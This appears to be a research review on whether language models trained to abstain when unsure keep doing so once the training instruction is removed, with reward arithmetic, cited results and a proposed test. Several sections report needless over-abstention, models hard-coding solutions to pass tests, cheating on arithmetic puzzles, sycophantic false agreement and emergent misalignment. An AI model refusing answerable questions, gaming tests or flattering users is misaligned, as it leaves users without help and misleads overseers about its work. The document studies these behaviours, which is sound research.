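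Kumaran and colleagues call this second round "free abstention", but it doesn't show uninstructed behaviour, because they told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry and that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. Even so, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of their analysis. That rate alone doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise when it was uncertain or recognised it and answered anyway.

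It is also possible to train knowing alone. After their attempt with stated targets failed, Wu and colleagues had the model give a probability p with every answer. In one version a right answer earns 2p − p² and a wrong one −p². If the chance of being right is q, the average reward is

2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²,

which is highest when p equals q. The researchers trained on mathematics, and on SimpleQA the model's calibration error was about as low as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are far larger. (Low calibration error is a weak test of knowing, since a model can achieve it by stating its average accuracy every time.) The model always answers under this scheme, so there is no particular reason to expect it to decline when someone asks it a plain question.

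### Two policies with the same reward

A model might face 100 questions, with a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 and a 10% chance on each of the other 40. Every training prompt contains an instruction to abstain when unsure, and an error loses 1 point, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. A model that has learned this perfectly answers the 60 easier questions, getting 57 right and 3 wrong on average, and abstains on the other 40.

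At least two policies, or rules for responding to prompts, fit that description. Under the conditional policy, the model abstains on hard questions when the instruction is present and answers every question when it is absent. Under the general policy, it abstains on hard questions with or without the instruction. Each cell below gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Policy | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
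|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 57, 3, 40 | 61, 39, 0 |
| General | 57, 3, 40 | 57, 3, 40 |

Both policies earn 57 − 3 = 54 points in training. So does a model that abstains on 20 of the 40 hard questions, or on any other number, when the instruction is absent. More training questions wouldn't distinguish these policies, and neither would a larger test set if every prompt in it carries the instruction, so one can't tell from the rewards how a model behaves without it. On questions without the instruction, the conditional policy makes thirteen times as many errors as the general one.

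A model can also get better at judging what it knows while making as many errors on plain questions as before. Suppose that, in the same example, the model couldn't tell the easy questions from the hard ones before training. It would give itself a 61% chance of getting each one right, so it would answer all 100 even with the instruction, and score 61 − 39 = 22. Learning to tell them apart would add 32 points to that score. But if the model then follows the conditional policy, it still gets 61 plain questions right and 39 wrong, so counting hallucinations on plain questions wouldn't reveal the improvement.

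### Three training mixtures

How much the reward constrains the model's answers to plain questions depends on how the developer handles those questions during training. The table gives each policy's score on the 100 questions without the instruction, in cases where training scores them.

| Training mixture | Conditional policy | General policy | Behaviour the reward favours on plain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
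| Every prompt carries the instruction | no score | no score | none |
| Plain questions scored for accuracy alone | 61 | 57 | guessing |
| Plain questions with a penalty of 1 for errors | 22 | 54 | abstaining when unsure |

If every training prompt includes the abstention instruction, the model's behaviour without it depends on how the model behaved before training and on how the training generalises. GPT-5-mini already abstained on most SimpleQA questions without the instruction, so a model's caution after training may predate the training.

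Scoring plain questions for accuracy alone is ordinary RLVR, and it produces the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. A model trained on this mixture should therefore abstain when instructed and guess otherwise. But at least with GRPO, the incentive is weaker on very hard questions, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of responses. If the model guesses eight times at a question with a 10% chance of success, all eight guesses are wrong 43% of the time. For a random birthday, the figure is 98%. Every response in such a group scores zero, as would an abstention, so the group produces no update. Any caution that had spread from the instructed prompts could therefore survive on nearly hopeless questions while disappearing on less difficult ones. This is an inference from the algorithm, and it would be easy to check.

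If training also penalises errors on plain questions, the model should learn to abstain on them, at least when they resemble the training questions. The training is then no longer conditional, because the instruction only adjusts a level of caution that the model learns anyway. Plain questions may not need to make up a large share of the training. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, which studied other traits, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) made a wanted behaviour persist better by putting a small, often repeated set of examples under varied ordinary prompts.

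### Measuring spillover

Spillover is a change in uninstructed behaviour that comes from training on instructed prompts. Let A be the share of questions on which the model abstains. Spillover is then

S = A(after training, plain) − A(before training, plain).

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, define a ratio that puts such a change in proportion. Their subject is a technique in which developers request an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model shows less of it later, but the ratio works for any trait. Applied to abstention, it is

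k = S / [A(after training, instructed) − A(before training, instructed)].

Suppose the model in the example abstained on none of the plain questions and 10 of the instructed ones before training, and that training raises the instructed figure to 40. If it now abstains on 15 plain questions, S is 15 percentage points and k is 15/30, or 0.5. The conditional policy gives k = 0. The general policy gives 40/30, or 1.33, which is above 1 because the instruction already had some effect before training. S itself and the gap that remains after training, here 40 − 15 = 25 points, are therefore also worth reporting, since k becomes unstable when training hardly changes the instructed behaviour.

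Which questions the model skips matters as much as how many. If all 15 abstentions fall on hard questions, the model avoids 13.5 errors on average and gives up 1.5 right answers. If they fall at random, it avoids about 6 errors and gives up about 9 right answers. Only the first pattern would be evidence that the model uses information about which questions it can answer, so S needs separate counts for questions the model would have got right and wrong.

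### Why caution might spread

Training on prompts with the instruction changes parameters that the model also uses on plain questions, so an update that makes "I don't know" more likely in one case may do so in the other. Wichers and colleagues estimated k in a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, which they trained on responses with traits such as playfulness and brevity. Across 32 comparisons, k was consistently close to 1, and a little lower where the changes were large. This result may not apply to abstention, because the traits were matters of style learned by imitation, and abstention depends on the question in a way that playfulness doesn't.

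A general rule may also be easier to learn than a restricted one. The evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data also gives villainous responses in unrelated settings. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a conference paper, reports that a model can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient. According to *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a forum post on the same work, the narrow solution turned into the general one when training continued without the constraint that had kept it narrow. A commenter on that post argues that a change of personality is easier to learn than an arbitrary condition, such as giving good answers only after a password, because the model must find a correlation between input and output to learn the condition.

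None of these sources discusses abstention, but applied to it, the argument is that "abstain when unsure" is a shorter rule than "abstain when unsure and told to". If every training prompt contains the same instruction, checking for it never increases the reward, so the model might come to ignore it. Wu and colleagues' model didn't respond to stated targets, which is consistent with this argument but isn't good evidence for it. The model could have ignored the number and still depended on the sentence containing it, and the division step in GRPO explains the failure well enough.

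Training might also change the model's self-image, loosely speaking. In the comments on *Inoculation prompting*, a 2025 forum post announcing the work by Wichers and colleagues and a related paper, one of the researchers suggests that training on cheating can strengthen a "reward hacking persona", a character the model already associates with cheating. Similarly, rewarding thousands of abstentions might strengthen the character of a careful answerer. The model would then answer carefully even without the instruction to abstain, and perhaps in other subjects too.

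Work by Kumaran and colleagues suggests another route. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, they found a pattern of internal activity that separates confident answers from hesitant ones. Weakening or strengthening this pattern moved the abstention rate between 66.5% and 7.0% with no change to the prompt. About two thirds of the effect came from changes in the model's confidence, and about a quarter from changes in how confidence led to abstention. If abstention training lowers confidence, its effects might appear wherever the model uses that signal. Training that only strengthens the response to an instruction would not have this wider effect.

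### Why caution might stay with the instruction

The opposing argument is that chat models already follow instructions, so a model can earn the reward by following this one more closely without changing in any other way. A commenter in the same forum discussion writes that an accurate training prompt "scopes the training, preventing it from spreading". Another participant had proposed telling models to report their own cheating during training, hoping they would also do so after release. He withdrew the idea because he thought the request would make them less likely to report cheating without it. Reporting one's own cheating is similar to admitting ignorance, since both are forms of honesty that developers want from models without having to ask. Nobody in the discussion tested his reasoning, however.

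Wichers and colleagues assume that training brings the instructed behaviour to whatever level the reward favours. The change on plain prompts is then the ratio k times the difference between that level and the instructed model's starting level. Suppose k = 1 and, of the same 100 questions, the model at first abstains on none without the instruction. If training raises its abstentions with the instruction from 10 to 40, it should end up abstaining on 30 without it. If training raises them from 38 to 40, it should end up abstaining on only 2 without it. After training, the two models would look identical whenever the instruction is present. So even if the effect of training spreads freely, a model that already followed the instruction well would change little on plain prompts.

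The comparison with a password also seems weak here, because a model has to learn what an arbitrary password means from nothing, whereas models already adjust their caution to the prompt. GPT-5-mini, for instance, almost stopped abstaining when told to guess. Training with a single fixed sentence gives a model no incentive to read the instruction. There is an incentive if the target varies between prompts, as in the training by He and colleagues, because a model that ignores the instruction scores worse at some targets.

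Spillover should therefore be smallest in a capable chat model trained on varying targets and largest in a raw pretrained model trained with one fixed sentence, though no source says this. The models trained by He and colleagues fall between these cases because they were pretrained models with little practice in following instructions, but were trained on varying targets.

A behaviour can also become conditional on an instruction for reasons unrelated to the instruction's meaning. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a 2026 forum post, describes experiments in which models were trained with an irrelevant fixed sentence in their prompts, and the learned behaviour was sometimes weaker when that sentence was removed. A model that stops abstaining when the instruction is removed may therefore have understood the instruction as a request, or it may only have associated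 abstaining with the instruction's wording.

### A test that would separate them

For a decisive test, researchers would mainly need to put the same questions to one model before and after training, with and without the instruction, which yields the four abstention rates in the formula for k. They would also make the model answer each question several times with abstention ruled out, to estimate its chance of being right. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) includes a similar comparison for a different behaviour, completing computer tasks without using more access than necessary. Training raised the success rate from 61.65% to 97.63% under the long training prompt and from 57.95% to 97.39% under a one-line prompt, which gives a k of about 1.1. The same layout would suit a test of abstention, except that a one-line prompt isn't the same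 as no instruction.

Explaining the result takes several copies of the model, trained on the same questions for the same number of steps.

| Copy | Sentence added to training prompts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Abstain if unsure | Errors cost 1 point |
| Irrelevant sentence | A fact about honey | Errors cost 1 point |
| Hidden penalty | None | Errors cost 1 point |
| Accuracy only | None | Right or wrong |

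The hidden-penalty copy shows how much caution this amount of training can produce on plain questions when nothing limits it. The accuracy-only copy shows how much answers to those questions change through training in general. The copy trained with the irrelevant honey sentence helps show whether the instruction's meaning matters or only its presence. If the instructed copy hardly abstains on plain questions but the honey copy abstains on many, the instruction's meaning has confined the caution to prompts that contain it. If the honey copy also stops abstaining once its sentence is removed, any fixed wording would have had the same effect. Tan and colleagues (2025), in the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, used irrelevant and placebo prompts for the same purpose.

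This control could be difficult to run because reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses that the model sometimes produces, and a model given only a fact about honey may never say "I don't know". The researchers would have to either start from a model that already sometimes abstains on plain questions, or give all copies the same brief preparation and take the "before" measurements afterward.

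An abstention test should also use more than one wording of the instruction. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma the prompt that had worked for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases at a threshold of 100%, and 13 produced abstention rates above 80%. With only the original prompt, one might have concluded that Gemma couldn't follow a threshold. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measures this dependence on wording by the standard deviation of a model's performance across paraphrases, before and after training. In experiments on judging search results, fine-tuning cut the standard deviation by 54–71% in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. At 8 billion, the result depended on which instruction was used in training, so an abstention test should train with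 at least two. On another task, whether a model wrote freely or chose between fixed labels could change the conclusion about its sensitivity, so the test should also count abstentions in more than one way.

The plain prompts need variety too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a suppressed behaviour returned most under prompts that put the model in an internal state like the one from training, and that similar wording was a poorer predictor. A prompt that looks plain to a person may therefore still cue the trained behaviour. According to the post on conditionalization, even the markers around a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, can act as a cue. Researchers should therefore delete only the sentence about abstaining in one version and the whole system prompt in another.

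Finally, the test should include questions on subjects absent from training, each asked with and without the instruction to abstain. Suppose a model trained on mathematics answers every history question when the instruction is missing. If it abstains sensibly on the same questions when instructed, it can estimate which answers are likely to be wrong but doesn't use those estimates without the instruction. If it still answers every question, its estimates may be poor. Asking for a probability with each answer would help show whether they distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

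## What do abstention-trained models do when the instruction is missing?

There is little direct evidence. Several groups have trained models to abstain and tested them on new questions, but none of the groups discussed below reports giving a trained model the same questions with and without the instruction, though someone else may have run that test. Some of these groups did change the subject, the form of the question or the number in the instruction, which comes closer to that test. How much each result shows depends on what the prompts contained.

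### Which prompts contained the instruction

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, put an instruction to abstain in all of their training prompts. For multiple-choice medical questions the wording was "Answer only if you are certain, else choose I Don't Know", and for mathematics it was nearly the same. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, instead told the model to answer briefly and then add whether it is "sure or unsure", and they counted "unsure" as an abstention. They used this prompt in training and testing.

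In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang trained a model to recognise questions that have no definite answer, for example because a necessary fact is missing. When they tested it on the multiple-choice set Abstain-QA, they deleted the "I don't know" option because their prompt already told the model that it could abstain on unanswerable questions.

It is harder to tell what prompts *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used, because its main text describes the reward in detail but doesn't give the wording of the prompt. Before training, the paper's Llama 3.1 8B model already abstained on about 15% of the questions in CRAG, a set of factual questions, when it had no documents to consult. The prompt may have invited this, or the model may have done it unasked. Two groups later re-ran TruthRL with an instruction in every prompt. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed sentence, and He and colleagues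 used their own confidence-target prompt, but neither re-run shows what the original prompts contained.

Telling models to abstain is not unusual in this field. *CalibraRL* (2026), a paper on answering questions from supplied documents, prompts the base models to reply with exactly "I don't know" when uncertain.

Older methods used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. R-Tuning (2024) finds questions the model gets wrong and trains it to express uncertainty on them. Alignment for Honesty (2024) also taught models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. According to Zhai and colleagues, this kind of training made models more accurate on the questions they answered, but they gave fewer correct answers overall.

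| Study | Instruction in training prompts | Instruction in test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL (Wei and colleagues) | Not given in the main text | Not given in the main text |
| Rewarding Intellectual Humility (Jha and colleagues) | Yes, "only if you are certain" | Yes, the same |
| Abstain-R1 (Zhai and colleagues) | Not established | Yes, at least on Abstain-QA |
| Semantic confidence reward (An and Xu) | Yes, "sure or unsure" | Yes, the same |
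| RLEC (He and colleagues) | Yes, with a stated target | Yes, with a stated target |
| R-Tuning | Not given in the later papers discussed here | Not given in the later papers discussed here |
| Alignment for Honesty | Not given in the later papers discussed here | Not given in the later papers discussed here |

### When every prompt contains the same sentence

Jha and colleagues trained two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3 4B, on about 8,000 questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and the reward r for "I don't know" varied between runs. A model with probability q of being right earns 2q − 1 on average by answering, so it should answer when q exceeds (1 + r)/2. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions.

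| Reward for abstaining | Implied target | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1, 50.8, 0 | 60.6, 39.3, 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4, 46.4, 7.0 | 60.0, 33.3, 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0, 6.0, 78.0 | 55.7, 27.0, 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0, 0, 100 | 48.0, 10.3, 41.0 |

All eight runs used the same instruction to answer only if certain, yet abstentions ranged from none to all. The models therefore took their level of caution from the reward and not from the ordinary meaning of "certain". (The test set had only around 100 questions, so a figure such as 41% could easily be off by 5 points, but the overall trend is far larger than that.)

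These gains don't show whether the models learned to abstain only when instructed or also without the instruction, because no two results differ only in whether the prompt mentioned abstaining.

Jha and colleagues ran one comparison of this kind, but on the untrained models. On ordinary multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, Qwen got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. With that option, it got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong, and abstained on 7.3%. Repeating this with the trained models would have been only a partial test, because "I don't know" was one of the lettered choices. A model that has learned to reply with a letter can't choose an option that has been removed, however unsure it is.

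Open-ended questions avoid this problem, and Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on competition mathematics. Before training, the model abstained on only 0.03% of the problems despite the instruction, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. The trained model never abstained, which shows that including an instruction in the training prompts does not guarantee that the model learns to follow it. The researchers then tried fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning, on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, that version abstained on 39% of the problems, answered 35% correctly and got 26% wrong.

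### A label that only the prompt asks for

In An and Xu's method, removing the prompt could have a more drastic effect. During training, the model answers each question ten times, and a second program groups the answers by meaning. An answer earns a point for the label "sure" if its group has at least five answers, and for "unsure" if the group is smaller. The model also earns rewards for being right and for following the format.

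An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and tested them on that set and three others. Their reliability score, from 0 to 100, combines how well the model keeps its right answers on questions it could answer before training with how well it abstains on the rest. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Llama scored 70.8 after their training, compared with 49.5 after R-Tuning and 55.0 when An and Xu only prompted it to express its confidence. Their method also scored higher than R-Tuning with Llama on the two other new sets, but not on ParaRel (74.3 against 79.0).

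However, the model learned to label its answers rather than withhold them. When it is unsure, it still writes its best guess and then adds the word "unsure". If a user asks a question without requesting the label, the model may leave it out and give only the guess. It might instead decline or add a caveat in its own words, but the reward covers neither. An and Xu's training could therefore improve a model's judgement of its own answers without reducing the errors that users see in ordinary conversation. This is an inference from the answer format, and they report no test of it.

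### New subjects and new kinds of question

Wei and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and train with GRPO on CRAG questions. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents, except for GSM8K's school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to the training material. Comparison questions are CRAG questions that name the candidate answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?". Each cell shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

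| Test | Before training | After TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| CRAG, all questions | 48.8, 43.5, 7.7 | 56.6, 19.4, 24.0 |
| CRAG, comparison questions | 49.5, 39.8, 10.7 | 68.9, 16.5, 14.6 |
| GSM8K | 83.0, 16.3, 0.7 | 84.6, 12.7, 2.7 |

Qwen2.5 7B improved similarly, with wrong answers on CRAG falling from 38.4% to 17.3%. The trained Llama abstained 84.5% of the time on CRAG questions so hard that almost no method got any right. On the comparison questions, most of the improvement came from better answers, since abstentions rose by only about 4 points.

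Wei and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge and not just patterns in one dataset. The results on new subjects support this to some extent, though the change on GSM8K is small. The results don't show whether the model needs to be told that it may abstain. If the prompts contained an instruction, they contained it for every subject. If they didn't, TruthRL is an example of training with a hidden penalty, and its results measure uninstructed behaviour but not the effect of removing an instruction.

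*Abstain-R1* involves a larger change of subject. Zhai and colleagues began with Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples from several fields, and then applied GRPO mainly to mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable. On those, "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, or 1 point if the model also correctly explained what was missing, and any other response earned 0. On solvable problems, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one earned 0 and "I don't know" lost 1. (Correct formatting earned a separate point.)

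This reward trains a model to detect flawed questions more than to abstain on questions beyond its ability. If a problem is solvable but far too hard for the model, it loses a point for answering "I don't know" but not for a wild guess. On Zhai and colleagues' main test, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the model gave a correct explanation on 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%.

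The improvement carried over unevenly to Abstain-QA, which was not part of the training. Among the questions counted as unanswerable, abstention rose from 35.8% to 60.6% on facts about people and things, and from 39.7% to 45.5% on Carnatic music, a South Indian classical tradition. Zhai and colleagues write that training also raised abstention on textbook subjects, but in their own results it fell slightly, from 15.0% to 14.6%.

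They also used SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions come from online question-and-answer sites and so are probably closer to what people ask a chatbot. The trained model declined 91.4% of these, up from 82.3%. SelfAware also contains 2,337 answerable questions, but Zhai and colleagues report results only on the unanswerable ones, where a model that declined everything would score 100%.

They also found that the prompt strongly affects abstention. The untrained model abstained on 9.4% of unanswerable questions, but on 59.2% when the prompt included five worked examples, one of them unanswerable. A stronger hint therefore achieved most of the increase that training did. Training may have taught the model to abstain without any hint, or it may only have made the existing weak hint sufficient. Only a prompt with no hint could distinguish the two.

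None of these results comes from an ordinary conversation, where a question might appear in the middle of a request for help with an email. The groups' main results also don't include a reworded version of the instruction, even those of Zhai and colleagues, who criticise earlier fine-tuning, including Alignment for Honesty, as brittle when the wording changes.

### Changing the number, and setting it to zero

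He et al. came closest to changing the instruction itself. In their re-run of TruthRL, the reward corresponds to a fixed target of 50%, and they used their confidence-target prompt in both training and testing. The resulting model is the fixed-penalty model mentioned earlier, which abstained about equally often at every target.

That result makes it a little more plausible that such a model would remain cautious with no instruction. But all those test prompts still included an instruction to reply "I am not sure" if the model wasn't confident enough, so its caution may have depended on that instruction.

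RLEC did teach a model to follow the number, but the appendices describe no training or test run without a target. The nearest case is a target of 0, which He and colleagues used when they wanted the model to answer everything.

Unlike a plain question, a target of 0 encourages guessing. This can greatly change how often a model abstains. For example, GPT-5-mini abstained on most plain SimpleQA questions but almost never when told to guess.

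RLEC's good accuracy at a target of 0 shows that the model can stop abstaining when told to, but not how often it would abstain on a question that states no target. The results He and colleagues report are compatible with any rate from almost zero to the rate at the strictest target.

They already had a suitable plain prompt, with directions to work through the problem step by step and put the final answer in a box. They used it to train their comparison model on right-or-wrong rewards, then tested that model with the confidence-target prompt. This is the reverse of the missing experiment, since the instruction was absent in training and present in testing. Giving the RLEC model the plain prompt would have needed only one more round of testing.

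### Needless abstention

If caution spreads to plain questions, the model will also decline some that it could have answered. The studies don't measure this on plain prompts, but they show how common it is under their own prompts. One way to estimate it is to compare each model with a similarly trained version that almost never abstained. The table shows, in percentage points, how many more questions the cautious version left unanswered and how many fewer right and wrong answers it gave as a result.

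| Cautious model and its comparison | More abstentions | Fewer right answers | Fewer wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL (Llama, CRAG) and right-or-wrong training | 23.8 | 3.7 | 20.1 |
| Jha and colleagues' Qwen, r = 0.3 and r = −0.5 | 41.0 | 12.6 | 29.0 |
| Abstain-R1 and training without unanswerable questions | 19.9 | 10.3 | 9.6 |

By this estimate, about 16% of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been right, as would about 30% of those withheld by Jha and colleagues' model. Both figures are below the targets implied by the rewards, 50% and 65%, so on average these abstentions were worthwhile. Even Granite's refusal to answer anything at r = 0.3 made some sense, because it earned 0.3 points per question, whereas the untrained model's responses would have earned about −0.02.

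*Abstain-R1* did worse. About half of the answers withheld in the last row, which covers only answerable questions, would have been right. Abstain-R1 got 57.2% of the answerable questions right, while the same model trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5%. Zhai and colleagues argue that their gains don't come at the expense of answerable questions, which is true in comparison with the untrained model. Part of the gap between the two trained versions may exist because the other one practised on more solvable problems. Separately trained models can also differ for other reasons, so the estimate is rough.

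The untrained model also abstained needlessly, declining 18.8% of the answerable questions and only 9.4% of the unanswerable ones, which is worse than abstaining at random. Abstain-R1 declined 20.4% of the answerable questions and 68.1% of the unanswerable ones, so training greatly increased abstention on unanswerable questions and barely increased it on answerable ones. Without the penalty for declining a solvable problem, the model declined 36.2% of answerable questions and its accuracy on them fell to 46.1%.

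The method used to grade answers during training can also cause needless abstention. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded TruthRL's answers with simple matching rules, the trained model answered only 3.6% of questions, all incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. The rules probably marked many correct answers as wrong because of their wording, so the model would have learned that answering was rarely rewarded.

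R-Tuning produced the most extreme case of abstention on a new subject. Wei and colleagues used their version of it to train a model on the CRAG questions, then tested the model on GSM8K. It abstained on 91.3% of the problems, although the original model had solved 83.0%. At least 74% of all the problems were therefore ones that the original model solved and the new one declined. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, without any abstentions, cut accuracy on GSM8K to 16.3%. The training seems to have damaged the model's mathematical ability, so some of the problems it declined may have been ones it could no longer solve.

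An and Xu saw a milder version of this. After R-Tuning on ParaRel, Llama's accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.5% on ParaRel and from 65.3% to 14.6% on science exam questions. With their own reward, accuracy on the science questions fell only to 52.4%. Testing a model only on questions like those in its training can therefore miss that it has become too cautious.

Some abstentions are more needless than others. *CalibraRL* sampled other responses to questions on which Llama 3 8B had abstained and found that the accuracy of those responses varied from question to question. A count of abstentions would not distinguish questions the model usually gets right from those it never gets right.

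### What the nearest evidence permits

Training can make a model abstain less even when the prompt allows it to abstain. On Zhai and colleagues' test, the version trained without unanswerable questions declined only 0.5% of the answerable questions and 4.4% of the unanswerable ones, both well below the untrained model's rates. The prompt, as they describe it, still allowed the model to abstain.

Abstention training might also have the opposite effect, making a model cautious even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. This effect would be less direct than in the first case, where the reward penalised abstentions on solvable problems. If every training prompt includes the instruction, any caution on plain questions has to generalise from prompts that include it. The results on new subjects make this plausible, because they show that learned caution can extend beyond the training questions, but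 they can't be used to estimate how far it would extend without the instruction.

Researchers could narrow the gap without training a new model, because Zhai and colleagues have released Abstain-R1 and its test questions, and the Qwen model it was trained from is also public. To measure spillover, researchers could give both models the questions with and without the sentence that permits abstention. They would first have to confirm that the training prompts contained that sentence, since otherwise they would be testing a model that had never depended on it.

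## What happens to other trained behaviours when the training instruction is removed?

Researchers have taught models many other behaviours with an instruction in the training prompt and then tested the models without it. Most of this work concerns inoculation prompting, which requests an unwanted behaviour in training to suppress it later. Abstention is a wanted behaviour, but the method does not require the behaviour to be unwanted. If requesting Spanish in training keeps a model from speaking Spanish by default, requesting abstention may also keep it from abstaining.

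Wichers and colleagues illustrate the method with coding exercises. They start with training data that show the unwanted behaviour. In one exercise, the task is to write a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number, and the prompt includes one test, which checks that the answer for 10 is 2. The solution in the training data returns 2 for every number. They then add a request for such solutions to every training prompt, for example that the code "should only work on the provided test case". They fine-tune the model to imitate the solutions, and finally give it new exercises without the request.

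### Spanish, capitals and hard-coded answers

In the simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics questions with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated chat prompts. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never spoke Spanish once that line was removed, but it still often wrote in capitals. When the line was instead "You always capitalize your responses", removing it left the model answering in Spanish with almost no capitals. Requesting Spanish during training also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, although this didn't happen with Qwen2.5-7B.

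Tan and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture in which half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without any added instruction, the trained model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included a request for Spanish, the model reliably answered in French if nobody requested a language.

In the coding experiment, Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, a pretrained model, only on hard-coded solutions. Models trained with a request for hard-coding later wrote fewer hard-coded solutions and more correct ones than models trained without it. With two of the four requests, the model did better than before training, probably because it still learned to follow instructions and write valid Python from the flawed solutions.

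Their experiment on agreement is closer to abstention, because the right response depends on the question. They trained Gemma 2B, a small chat model from Google, on conversations in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks if it is right. In the training data the user is always right, and each answer praises the user, confirms the guess and works through the problem. A model can learn from this to confirm wrong guesses too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts made the model confirm fewer wrong guesses later, but slightly reduced its accuracy. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Most training instructions that asked for praise reduced later praise but not false agreement.

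Both groups checked whether any added instruction would have the same effect. Wichers and colleagues tried unrelated instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#" for the coding exercises and "Answer in English" for the mathematics, and these worked much less well than requests for the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues used a stricter control when they trained a model on insecure code. A prompt describing a model whose code often has a subtle error greatly reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but a placebo with almost the same wording and no mention of errors did not.

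In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) repeated the coding and agreement experiments on newer and larger models. Following Dymkiewicz and colleagues, they added clean examples, which show only the wanted behaviour and come with prompts that don't request the unwanted one. The table gives the percentage of test answers that showed the unwanted behaviour.

| Model and behaviour | Plain test, trained without the request | Plain test, trained with the request | Request in the test, before training | Request in the test, after training with it |
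|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, hard-coding | 96.3 | 4.9 | 31.5 | 75.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, hard-coding | 98.5 | 5.3 | 96.9 | 80.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, hard-coding | 87.1 | 5.7 | 40.1 | 80.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, false agreement | 29.8 | 17.7 | 51 | 50.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, false agreement | 14.9 | 14.7 | 19 | 32.9 |

Without the request, hard-coding nearly vanished in all three models. False agreement fell only in Qwen, and by less than half. (Gemma hadn't become sycophantic to begin with.) The clean examples may have caused part of the large drops, so the table doesn't show the effect of the request alone.

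Removing the instruction had an equally large effect in *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies how models learn to cheat on arithmetic puzzles. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, cheated nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included the line used in training, and almost never without it.

### Less to learn, or a lesson tied to the request

Tan and colleagues suggest that the request leaves the model with less to learn. Fine-tuning raises the probability of each word in the training answer. If the model gives a word probability p, the push on that word's score is proportional to 1 − p, so improbable words get the largest push. For a Spanish word at the start of an answer, p might be 0.001 without the request, so 1 − p is 0.999. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the prompt, p might be 0.95, and 1 − p falls to 0.05. The request doesn't make the capitals more probable, so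 the model still learns them.

Alternatively, the model might learn the behaviour in full but tie it to situations marked by the request, and so behave differently when the request is missing. The forum post *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* attributes part of the effect to this.

The spillover ratio k, which is the change on plain prompts divided by the change on instructed ones, distinguishes the two accounts. If the model simply has less to learn, training changes its behaviour by similarly small amounts on both kinds of prompt, so k can stay close to 1. If the model ties what it learns to the request, its behaviour can change a great deal on instructed prompts and hardly at all on plain ones, so k is close to 0.

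The failure of irrelevant instructions supports the idea that there is less to learn. If an instruction served only as a label, a sentence about C# should work as well as any other. Wichers and colleagues add support with their finding that a request works better if it produces more of the behaviour before training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of their five tests. Tan and colleagues varied the request's meaning while keeping its wording the same. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B that a character called Bob answers in Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals with "You are Bob" in the prompt. The prompt suppressed Spanish about as well as a direct request, although it names no language. The same method had a weaker effect with Alice, a character who answers in capitals.

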